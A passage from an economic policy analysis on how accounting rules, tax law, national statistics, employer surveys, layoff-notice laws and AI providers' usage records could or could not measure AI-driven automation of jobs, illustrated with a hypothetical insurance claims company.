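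In another of Deloitte's examples, a software company builds an AI tool that extracts terms from contracts, using existing technology, and then writes an accounting analysis of them, which is new. The company can correctly treat this as one project or as two. Suppose the claims company faces the same choice. Its engineers spend $25,000 a month on a program that reads claim files using established methods, and $25,000 a month on an unproven program that decides the claims. Managers approve the work at the start of January, and by the end of September tests show that the second program works.

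- As a single project, only the work from October to December qualifies, so the asset is $150,000.
- As two projects, the reading program qualifies from January, so the asset is $375,000.
- Under the old rules, if the company had finished its planning by January, the asset could be the full $600,000.

The company's profit for the year would be $5.63 million, $5.85 million or $6.08 million, even though it would have done the same work and automated the same jobs in all three cases.

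The FASB chose not to define a "software project". KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) warns that firms "may make different judgments, even in similar circumstances" about which features are novel and how much testing is enough. It also says that practice under the old rules has not always been consistent, because most developers now work in short, repeated cycles rather than clear stages. KPMG describes what accountants encounter and does not estimate the size of the differences, but the example suggests that they can be large relative to a firm's software spending.

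Managers who want to report a higher profit could use this freedom to split a project into parts, declare a feature proven sooner, or record more of their engineers' time as development. Later write-offs would reduce future profits, but a firm could offset them by capitalizing more every year. Auditors can challenge such choices, and Crowe says a firm may not capitalize its early experiments just because the final model worked. The rules alone are not evidence of how often managers do this. A tax on capitalized software would instead encourage managers to expense as much as they could.

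Outsiders would struggle to see either kind of adjustment. The FASB considered requiring firms to publish a yearly reconciliation of their capitalized software and a separate line for the cash they spent on it. According to KPMG, the board dropped both ideas. Many private US companies, possibly including the claims company, do not have to publish accounts.

### AI agents that write the software

Engineers increasingly use AI agents to write and test code, and a firm can capitalize the cost of those agents under the same rules as engineers' pay. Deloitte says the accounting treatment depends on what the AI did, what the firm was paying for, and whether the firm can link the cost to a particular project, regardless of whether the provider bills by the token.

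In one of its examples, a company pays $1 million in advance for 1 million AI credits and expects to use them all. In one month it uses 200,000 credits to build a new system, 100,000 to maintain old software and 50,000 for research. It capitalizes the $200,000 for the new system and expenses the other $150,000. In another example, a company pays $1 million for up to 5 billion tokens but expects to use only about 600 million. The payment is a fixed fee for access because it would be the same however much the company used. The company therefore expenses all of it, even if it records which tokens went into new software. Two firms could build the same system with the same AI and record different assets because their contracts differed.

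An AI subscription for the whole office is an expense, while a subscription that only one project team can use, solely to build that project, can become an asset. Most capitalized AI spending is on AI that builds software. The cost of AI that does a firm's everyday work is usually an expense. If the claims company used an agent to write its claims program, the cost of the tokens for writing the code could become an asset, but the cost of tokens it later bought to decide claims would not.

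The balance sheet would not separate the agent's work from the engineers' either. If the company replaced two engineers with an agent that cost the same, it would have automated software development, but the value of its software asset could stay the same.

### The international standard

Listed companies in the European Union and many other countries follow international standards instead of US rules. The relevant standard, IAS 38, covers intangible assets, which are assets without physical form. IFRScommunity's *Recognition and Cost of Intangible Assets (IAS 38)* lists its main tests: the asset must be identifiable, the firm must control its future benefits, and those benefits must be probable. A customer does not control a provider's AI model, so a subscription to one would normally be an expense, as it is in the US.

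Under IAS 38, a firm that builds its own software always expenses research. It capitalizes development once it can show that the project is technically feasible, that it intends and is able to finish the work, and that it can measure the cost reliably. This test also relies on managers' judgement. A claims company in Paris and another in Chicago could start capitalizing identical projects in different months, so a government comparing domestic and foreign firms would have to allow for the difference.

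### What the tax office sees

US firms calculate taxable profit separately from the profit in their accounts, under different rules for software. Section 174A of the tax code treats all spending on software development as research spending, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Understanding the OBBBA Research or Experimental Expenditure Procedures for Tax Professionals*. Between 2022 and 2024, firms had to spread the cost of domestic research over five years and foreign research over 15, according to Dean Dorton's *IRS Issues Guidance on Research and Experimental Expenditures*. Since 2025, they have been able to deduct the cost of domestic research immediately. They can also spread it over at least 60 months, or over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *New R&E Expensing Procedures Are Complex With Favorable Options* (2025).

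On route 2, the company could have deducted only $60,000 in the first year under the 2022 rules, because the five-year deduction period started halfway through the year. It can now deduct the full $600,000, which cuts its first-year tax by $113,400 more than under the 2022 rules, at the 21% rate. The company can still capitalize the same $600,000 in the accounts it shows to shareholders and lenders.

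The 2022 rules were worse for firms, but they may have improved measurement because firms could not deduct software development in full in the first year and had to separate it from their other costs. The rules also gave firms a reason to call it something else, a problem with research spending generally. Firms now have less need to separate these costs, except for research done abroad, which still takes 15 years to deduct, as Mondaq reported in 2026. If the company's engineers worked abroad, it could deduct only $20,000 of their $600,000 in pay in the first year.

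Under a separate set of rules, a firm normally writes off ready-made software over three years, but bonus depreciation, the extra first-year deduction that also applies to equipment, allows it to deduct the whole price at once. Fees for AI services and contractors are ordinary business costs. If the company's engineers work in the United States, it can therefore deduct the $600,000 in the first year on all four routes, and the tax office cannot tell from the total deduction which one the company chose.

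### How statisticians estimate software

National statisticians need a figure for software investment, but firms' own accounts are too inconsistent to supply it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates the country's gross domestic product (GDP), estimates the software that firms write for themselves mainly from programmers' pay. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) describes the method:

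1. Multiply the number of programmers and systems analysts in an industry by their average wage.
2. Halve the result, on the assumption that they spend half their time on new or improved software.
3. Subtract the pay of those in the computer services industry who write custom software for sale, because the BEA counts that software elsewhere.
4. Add employee benefits, the cost of other inputs, and the use of equipment.

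The result was $93.0 billion in 2023 and $97.4 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's FRED data series *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*.

For the claims company's four engineers, the method would give $300,000 in wages plus the other costs, however much of their pay the company capitalized. The result doesn't depend on managers' judgement, but it relies on a fixed assumption about how programmers spend their time. An engineer who only maintains old systems counts the same as one who builds new ones. These differences may average out across an industry, but they would not at a firm with four engineers.

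Counting programmers will also become less reliable as AI writes more code. If the claims company replaced two engineers with a coding agent, the wage estimate would fall from $300,000 to $150,000 even if the company wrote just as much software. The total would recover only if the allowance for other inputs rose enough to cover the agent's cost.

Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, statisticians at the BEA, give examples of how its accounts treat AI in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a telephone company buys AI software for customer service for $100, the BEA records $100 of software investment. If the company builds the software itself, the BEA records $50 of research and $50 of software. If a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, the BEA treats the fee as an ordinary cost of production, not as investment.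 AI does not have its own line in the accounts in any of these cases.

In June 2025, the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international framework for calculating GDP, which includes a label for AI. A draft of its chapter on digital products, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, places AI in a category called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to show AI as a separate part of the total. AI built into equipment counts as equipment, so the software in a self-driving vehicle would not appear under AI. Most cloud services count as ordinary costs of production, but a software licence counts as an asset if it lasts more than a year or if it is a one-year licence that renews automatically.

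Even national statisticians have doubts about a separate AI figure. In a United Nations consultation on the change, about two-thirds of respondents gave medium or high importance to making AI more visible. They agreed less about reporting it separately, and several pointed out that AI is hard to separate from other software and databases.

The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates AI investment in EU countries without asking firms to separate AI from other spending. It multiplies broad spending totals by AI shares drawn from patents, university courses and workforce data. If the AI share for software were 5% and a country spent €10 billion on software, the estimate would be €500 million. This can work for a country, but applying it to individual firms would assign AI spending to a firm that used none and understate it at a firm that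 spent heavily.

The three sets of records treat the claims company's first-year spending as follows:

| Route | Company accounts | US tax | National accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI service | Expense of $600,000 | Full deduction | Bought service |
| 2. Own system | Asset of up to $600,000, the rest an expense | Full deduction available for US engineers | Software investment, from half the engineers' wages plus other costs |
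| 3. Contractor with AI | Expense of $600,000 | Full deduction | Bought service |
| 4. Contractor abroad | Expense of $600,000 | Full deduction | Imported service |

### Whether a separate line for AI spending would help

Capitalized software is a poor proxy for automation. It includes websites and accounting systems that may not replace any workers, and it leaves out most rented AI. The amount also changes when a firm adopts a new accounting rule. A large increase might justify asking a firm what it had built, but a tax on capitalized software would fall on route 2 and miss the automation on routes 1 and 3.

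Reporting total AI spending, whether or not a firm capitalizes it, would remove some of these problems. In October 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) proposed such a question for a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Firms would report one figure covering AI purchases, subscriptions, usage charges and the cost of AI products they built themselves. Trial questions would cover spending on AI agents, coding tools, and internal or customer-facing uses. The Census Bureau had been planning to drop the survey's question about capital spending on software, starting with survey year 2025.

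On this question the claims company would report $600,000 on route 1, and up to $600,000 on route 2 if it counted its engineers' work as AI development. It would report nothing on route 4, and probably nothing on route 3, where it buys decided claims rather than AI. If the contractor were American, it would report its own AI purchases, so a national total would include that spending but the claims company's figure would not.

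A firm's total AI spending, like a provider's invoice, would not show whether the AI replaces workers or assists them, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that tracking this spending would help show which is happening. Researchers could compare AI spending with payroll across thousands of firms to look for a pattern that one firm's figures would not reveal.

The foundation also concedes that AI is becoming harder to separate from other software as providers build it into existing products. A firm that bought an office package with an AI assistant would have to decide how much of the price to report as AI spending, and the seller would face the same decision under a tax on AI sales. Firms answering a survey may report too much or too little, but a tax on AI spending would encourage them all to report the lowest figure. Requiring firms to name the sellers, as the Sanders bill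 would, could make underreporting easier to catch.

Finding out what the AI did would take much more detailed records. In one of Deloitte's examples, an engineer uses an agent to write new code and repair an existing system in the same session. The company can split the cost between the two tasks only because it has linked the provider's usage logs to its own project records. Firms that want to capitalize their AI costs have a reason to keep such records, but the claims company on route 1 does not, because its whole bill is an expense whatever the AI does.

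## Whether employers will report automation themselves

The claims company's accounts do not show what its AI does, but its managers know roughly which work the AI took over. A government could ask them. Several US states have started to do so, and the federal government already surveys businesses about AI.

### The case for collecting data first

Choi and Connell warn that a fixed policy on automation taxes commits a government to one view of what AI will do to jobs, which is also a reason to collect data. Giella reports that Rep. Sara Jacobs, who sponsored H.R. 10044, also backs a federal reporting bill because "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will change work. In New York, state senator Michelle Hinchey and Assembly member Harry Bronson want large employers to report every year on jobs lost and gained through AI. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition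 Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) presents their bill as a way to decide where the state should pay for retraining.

A badly designed reporting duty also does less harm than a badly designed tax, because it mostly wastes firms' time rather than changing how they work.

Opponents doubt that employers know the answer. George Borrello, a Republican state senator, was unsure whether a business that uses ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He suggested that the state run a survey if it wants to know how AI affects jobs.

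### What the Census Bureau's survey measures

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. It has included a question about AI use since September 2023. At first, businesses reported whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In late 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function.

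Under the old wording, the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025. The new wording raised it to about 17%, adding about as much to measured use as the previous two years of growth. A furniture maker that used AI only to write job adverts could truthfully have changed its answer from no to yes when the wording changed.

On routes 1 and 2, where a program decides its claims, the claims company would answer yes under either wording. It would also answer yes if it kept all 100 handlers and gave each an AI assistant. On route 3 it would probably answer no, because the contractor uses the AI. As with the Spanish survey of robots, a yes does not show how much a firm uses the technology or whether it replaced anyone.

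Extra survey questions can measure automation more directly. Census Bureau economists added some in the winter of 2023–24 and found that firms often used AI for tasks that workers had done, but few had cut jobs because of it. Both findings can be true if the workers moved to other tasks or the firm was growing.

### Why other surveys find much higher use

In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 88% of respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. Gallup found in the third quarter of that year that 45% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. Both figures are far higher than the Census Bureau's 10% or 17%, but surveys of the same economy can differ this much.

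Imagine an economy of 100 firms. Ninety have 10 employees each, and nine of these use AI. The other ten have 500 employees each, and eight of these use AI. At every firm that uses AI, 40% of employees use it.

| What the survey counts | Measured AI use |
|---|---|
| Every firm equally | 17% |
| Only the ten large firms | 80% |
| Employees who work at a firm that uses AI | 69% |
| Employees who use AI themselves | 28% |

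The Census Bureau's headline figure weights a ten-person firm and a 500-person firm equally, and most firms are small. Surveys of executives tend to reach larger organisations, and people interested in AI may be more likely to respond. Worker surveys pick up use that managers don't know about, such as a claims handler who asks a chatbot to tidy a letter.

The surveys also cover different periods. Gallup's 45% includes people who used AI a few times a year, while the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. Only 10% of employees in the Gallup survey used AI every day. A law that applied to firms "using AI" would therefore cover many more or fewer firms depending on how it defined use.

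### Better questions, and limits on using the answers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would add more detailed AI questions to five federal surveys, including this one and the Annual Business Survey, which supplied the US robot figures. The questions would cover the type of AI, how often people use it, which occupations or tasks it affects most, and whether it changes how long work takes. The answers could help separate automation from augmentation across an industry. Limiting the questions to language models would make answers easier to compare but leave out other software that replaces workers.

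The draft would also set up a voluntary programme in which AI companies and their customers share anonymised data on AI use at work. The government could use the data only for statistics, not to enforce regulations or bring antitrust cases. Federal law already protects firms' answers to Census Bureau surveys in a similar way.

This protection makes firms more likely to answer honestly, because they face no tax or penalty for admitting that they replaced workers. But it also prevents the government from using a firm's answers to tax that firm or decide whether a rule applies to it. For those purposes, the government would need reports for which it can hold firms accountable.

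### New York's unticked box

New York was the first to ask employers to report automation themselves. In March 2025, on Governor Kathy Hochul's instructions, its labour department added a box to the form that employers file before a mass layoff. Employers should tick the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology.

HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* reports that more than 160 companies had filed notices by early 2026 and none had ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools. In May 2026, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found no notice that listed AI as a cause, and Giella mentions none in her December article.

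A simple calculation shows how much one can learn from this. If AI contributed to a share *p* of the companies' layoffs, and every employer filled in the form correctly, the chance that none of 160 companies would tick the box is:

chance of no ticks = (1 − p)^160

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about one in five, so the result would not be surprising. If *p* is 5%, the chance is less than one in 3,000. Either AI contributed to very few of these layoffs, or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

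National Law Review suggests several reasons why employers might have left the automation box blank. The state changed the form but not the law behind it, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. They may also not know what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause of a layoff. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the box as mandatory but likewise notes that the state has not defined its terms. The penalties it lists, $500 a day plus up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, are for failing to file a notice, so an employer that files on time but leaves the box blank takes much less risk.

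Ticking the box is risky for employers. Sarah Rodehorst, head of the software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that blaming AI for a layoff carries "real reputational risk" (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). The notice also goes to the workers losing their jobs and to their representatives, who could use it in a dispute. Gutstein and Uddin advise employers to document how they decide on job cuts, partly to limit their legal exposure.

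### Why the Challenger count is so much higher

Challenger, Gray and Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from a little under 5% to 21%.

This count differs from New York's partly because Challenger counts jobs nationwide, while the New York figure counts companies that filed notices in one state. A few very large announcements could account for most of the 142,393 cuts. A company might also blame AI for a national cut of 10,000 jobs but close its New York office because the lease was ending. Its announcement and the blank box on its New York notice would then both be accurate.

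The timing also differs, because the New York results cover roughly the first year of the new form, when employers blamed AI for a much smaller share of job cuts than they did later in 2026. A fairer test would compare notices and announcements from the same companies in the same months.

The audience also affects what a company says. A chief executive who tells investors that AI has made 5,000 jobs unnecessary makes the company sound more efficient, whereas blaming weak sales or admitting to overhiring makes it sound troubled. Executives therefore have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in an announcement, while the lawyers and personnel staff who prepare a layoff notice have a reason to play it down.

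Neither figure is a good estimate of how many jobs AI replaced, but Challenger's count shows which employers say they are automating. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that AI had returned as a reason in November "after three quiet months", and that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing it as well as technology companies. If the count can stay low for three months while AI use keeps growing, it probably depends heavily on what a few large employers decide to announce.

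### Which layoffs require a notice

On routes 1 and 2, the claims company would have to file a New York notice if it laid off its 40 handlers at once, and it should tick the box. According to Gutstein and Uddin, the state's rules cover private employers with at least 50 full-time workers. A layoff counts if, within 30 days, it affects at least 25 full-time workers who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 workers whatever their share. The employer must give 90 days' notice.

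The same layoff would not require a notice in California. The state's new law, SB 951, applies only to sites with at least 75 workers, when the employer lays off at least 50 of them within 30 days, closes the site or moves it at least 100 miles away. The federal rule would not apply either, because it covers employers with at least 100 workers that lay off at least 50 at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). An early draft of SB 951 would have covered the claims company, because it set the layoff threshold at 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was lower.

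Small cuts at large employers are also easy to miss. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the New York State Nurses Association, a union, blamed AI for the loss of 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. That is too few jobs to require a mass-layoff notice in New York. The union has its own reasons to blame AI, but without a notice the state has no statement from the hospital to compare with the union's.

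### How large a part AI must play

California became the third state with a rule of this kind when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. Giella says it takes effect in July 2027, but the signed text sets no date, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. Connecticut requires employers to assess in their notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

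California requires more detail than New York. An employer whose layoff meets the "in whole or in substantial part" test must report the job functions that the technology will take over, the type of technology, and the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost mainly because of it. The notice must also carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The signed text, as the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces it, defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce its output, but does not define "automated technology" or "substantial". A program that follows a fixed rule, such as paying every claim below $500, might not count as AI but would probably count as automated technology. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the existing penalties of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice unchanged.

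The U.S. House of Representatives draft would add a similar duty to federal layoff notices. When AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoffs, the employer would describe the AI and its use, estimate the percentage of job losses due to it, and list any retraining the employer had offered. The Labor Department would issue guidance on making the estimate. An employer would comply if it made the statement and estimate in good faith.

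Employers could make different estimates in good faith. Suppose the claims company loses 20% of its customers in the same year that an AI service takes over 25% of its claims work. It then needs 60 handlers instead of 100 (100 × 0.8 × 0.75). If the company counts the lost customers first, it attributes 20 of the 40 lost jobs to AI, or 50%. If it counts AI first, it attributes 25 to AI, or 62.5%. Nothing in the company's records makes one order correct. Guidance could prescribe an order, which would make firms' figures easier to compare.

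The draft also proposes a study of help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, partly based on an existing programme for workers who lose theirs to foreign trade. The study would consider whether workers should petition the Labor Department and what evidence they would need. Petitions would let the department hear from people other than the employer about why the jobs disappeared.

A separate federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a version in June 2026.

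### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

The claims company could avoid a notice altogether by not replacing handlers who leave. If 20 left each year, the company would go from 100 handlers to 60 in two years without laying anyone off. It would have automated as much as if it had cut the 40 jobs in one day, but New York's form would not apply.

California's legislature dropped from SB 951 a requirement that employers report a halt in hiring. Violations would have carried fines of up to $500 a day, according to CalMatters. The final law instead requires the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring and report by January 2028. The report may recommend a notice of this kind.

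New York's AI Labor Information Act, sponsored by Hinchey and Bronson, would cover attrition. By 1 March each year, publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, the jobs and hours it had added, and the posts they had decided not to fill because of it. The New York State Senate's bill page describes these as posts left unfilled "in full or in part" because of AI. This is a looser test than California's. The state labour department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business.

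Under the act, the claims company would report 40 displaced workers on route 1 if it laid them off, or 40 unfilled posts over two years if it relied on attrition. It would report the four engineering jobs it created on route 2. But it might have nothing to report on route 3 if it did not know that its contractor used AI. The five-person start-up would be too small to report. A private company that automated half of its 100 jobs might also be too small, since it would have only 50 employees left.

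A growing firm that uses software instead of creating new posts is harder to cover, because it may never have planned the posts in enough detail to say that it decided not to fill them. Two firms that automated the same amount could report different numbers because only one had drawn up a hiring plan.

Both houses passed the act in June 2026, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly. Borrello objected to a fine of $500 a day for companies that do not report. A company that never reported would be fined $182,500 a year, almost the same as the $183,600 in payroll tax that the claims company saves. The Business Council of New York State also opposes the bill and calls the annual report "intensive" in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*.

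The act may not become law. Governor Hochul had not signed it by 4 September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported pressure on her, and there has been no clear sign of a decision since. In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be wrong (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

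Another New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would give officials more information to check. It would apply to employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state that eliminate jobs, or make large cuts in hours, mainly because of AI or other automated technology. National Law Review reports that their notices would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the AI supplier. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place on a retraining programme. Employers that broke the rules could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.

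Those consequences would give employers stronger reasons both to comply and to deny that AI caused the job losses. But the state could compare the employer's account with the AI supplier's once it knew the supplier's name. On route 1, the claims company would have to name its AI supplier, which has records of what the company bought and may have records of what the AI did.

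## Whether AI providers' usage records show which work is automated

On route 1, the claims company's AI provider has billing records that show how many tokens the company bought and what it paid. It also has usage telemetry, or records of how customers use its models, which may include the content of each request and the model's output. If employers don't report automation accurately, a government could use these records instead, but it would need to know how to interpret them and whether the provider counted honestly.

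### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Economic Index began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), and the latest edition (Anthropic, 2026) appeared in June. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results. It also uses Claude to classify anonymised conversations by answering a fixed set of questions about them.

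Claude identifies the task a conversation concerns by matching it to an entry in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. If a claims handler asked for help with a letter to a customer, the nearest entry might be the one for replying to correspondence on matters such as damage claims.

Another question is how the user worked with the model. Anthropic has five types, which it groups into automation and augmentation:

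| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for corrections ("make it more casual") | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task with the model over several exchanges | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks the model to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
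| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

Anthropic publishes the results as shares of conversations. In one week of February 2026, its sample included 4,704 consumer conversations from the United Arab Emirates. The two automation types made up 41.9% of these, with 32.6% directive and 9.3% feedback loops. The three augmentation types made up 55%, and the rest fitted none of the five types.

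The published data give the place, product and task but not the customer, and Anthropic leaves out any task with fewer than 15 conversations to protect privacy, so a tax office could not look up the claims company in them. The provider could probably calculate a figure for one customer, though. For a survey of about 9,700 users, Anthropic linked each person's answers to up to 20 of their sessions and calculated the share that was automated. With 20 sessions, sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points when the true share is 50%. With 1,000 requests from one firm it would be less than two points, so sample size would not be the main difficulty.

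### The latest shares

Conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, are split about equally between augmentation and automation. In January 2025, 56% were augmentation and 41% were automation. Automation was slightly ahead by August, at about 49% to 47%, but augmentation led again by November, at 52% to 45%, according to the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). The trade news site PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026.

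Businesses often connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), as the claims company would on route 1. Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation in its September 2025 edition, which is the last exact figure in the main reports. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share of API use had "decreased sharply" by February.

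PPC Land attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies workflows that are split into many small calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way and had come to account for a large part of the API sample. Anthropic labels the calls as separate tasks, so businesses may not have handed less work to AI in those months.

The way a tool divides its work into calls can change a firm's automation share. Suppose the claims company's program sends 1,000 automated requests a day, and its remaining handlers hold 200 back-and-forth conversations with an assistant. Its automation share is 83%. If the assistant's maker then redesigns it so that each conversation becomes ten calls, all labelled augmentation, the share drops to 33%, even though the same people and programs are doing the same work.

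Whether work is recorded as automated also depends on the product used. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic would probably class the first as augmentation and the second as automation, although both users ended up with an article. Anthropic also suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory of past conversations, pushed consumers towards augmentation in late 2025. If a firm's tax depended on its automation share, an update to its provider's product could change how much it owed.

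### What the label leaves out

Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the model completes a task with little or no input from the user. Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition, by contrast, depends on whether a person did the task before or would have done it. The two can disagree at the claims company:

| What the company does | Likely label in the telemetry | Has a machine taken over a person's task? |
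|---|---|---|
| A program sends each claim to the model, which decides it, and 40 handlers leave | Automation | Yes |
| A handler asks for a letter in one request, checks it and sends it | Automation | Only if writing the letter counts as a task of its own |
| Handlers work through each claim with the model, so 60 can do the work of 100 | Augmentation | No, but 40 jobs disappear |
| The model summarises every closed claim, which nobody did before or would have done | Automation | No |

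Anthropic acknowledges in its January edition that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how often a conversation replaces or assists work that people would otherwise have done. It thinks data entry clerks probably lose tasks this way, but is much less sure how a conversation about a lecture affects the time a teacher spends lecturing.

Claude answers several questions about each conversation, including whether a person could have done the task without AI. In the United Arab Emirates sample, it answered yes for 86% of conversations. This is close to what a government would want to know, but it doesn't show whether the firm would have paid a person to do the task. Many people could write a summary that no employer would have paid them to write. Only the firm could know what it would have done without AI, and it may not be sure.

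Users can supply part of the answer. In the survey linked to the June edition, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. In those cases, AI probably replaced paid work, often done by someone outside the user's own firm. The respondents were frequent Claude users who chose to take part, so the figure may not hold for other people.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which is consistent with the earlier example of attrition. A provider's logs don't record a customer's decision to leave a post unfilled.

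A firm that holds both its usage data and its personnel records can learn more by comparing them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic, where they work, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, and the company hired for a smaller share of junior technical posts.

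This is probably the best evidence of its kind, but the ratio does not mean that AI had taken over six-sevenths of the work, because one person can run several agents at once and much of the agents' output needs checking. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. An AI company is also an unusual employer, so the claims company might see a very different pattern.

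### Other providers' studies and payment data

OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies that use different categories. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorts messages by whether the user is asking for information or advice, wants the model to produce something, or is expressing a thought. About half of the messages were requests for information or advice, and about 40% were requests to produce something. Microsoft's researchers studied 200,000 conversations with its Bing Copilot assistant and classified the user's goal separately from what the AI did. In about 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's actions had no activity in common.

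Microsoft's method helps distinguish augmentation from automation. If a handler wants to value a damaged car and the AI explains how, the handler is valuing and the AI is teaching, which suggests augmentation. If the AI produces the valuation, both the handler's task and the AI's are described as valuing, and automation is more likely, though the handler may be using the valuation as a second opinion.

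The three schemes' figures cannot simply be added together, because their categories differ. When a handler revises a draft letter with the model five times, the work is classed as augmentation under Anthropic's scheme and as producing something under OpenAI's, which does not record whether a person stayed involved. A government that wanted a combined figure would have to make every provider use the same categories and the same classifier.

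Even then, each provider would see only its own sales. If the claims company sent half its claims to one provider's model and half to another's, each provider would see half of the automation. Anthropic's API figures also leave out customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, according to a footnote in the March edition. On route 3 the provider's customer is the contractor, so the claims company doesn't appear in the provider's records. On route 4 the provider correctly has no records, but it can't distinguish a firm on this route from one that buys its AI elsewhere.

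Payment data cover more AI sellers than one provider's usage records do. Ramp, whose data showed firms spending less on freelance marketplaces, also publishes an index of how many of its business customers pay for AI. Its records could show that the claims company paid $600,000 to one AI provider and $20,000 to another, while each provider would know only about its own sales. Like an invoice, these records would not show whether the AI decided claims or helped the handlers. AI that a firm buys as part of a cloud bill or an office package may not look like AI spending, and free tools do not appear in the records.

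A government could use payments to find a firm's AI suppliers, then ask those suppliers what the firm used AI for. That would be much more intrusive than the Economic Index, which reports on groups of anonymous users. The claims company's requests contain details of its customers' accidents, illnesses and addresses, and the provider would have to classify those requests for the state and link the results to the company by name.

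### Why tokens are a poor unit of work

Token counts only roughly indicate how much work AI does, even within one provider's products. Providers already count tokens for billing, so a government could use the counts to estimate the amount of work without determining what the AI did.

The token count for the same text depends on the language and on the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about tokenizers, because a tax per token would encourage providers to split text into fewer tokens. They are more concerned about differences between languages. If a letter took 400 tokens in English and 800 in another language, an insurer serving customers in the second language would appear to automate twice as much as one serving customers in English.

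Token use varies even more with the kind of output. In the June edition, work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while those that produced an explanation used about a fifth as many. Building an app may well be more work than explaining something, and Anthropic finds that conversations about better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. For example, conversations on marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those on editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much.

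But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), yet conversations on their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A fixed charge per token would therefore collect about twenty times as much from a typical conversation on a statistical assistant's task as from one on a pharmacist's. The difference in token counts does not show that AI has automated twenty times as much work.

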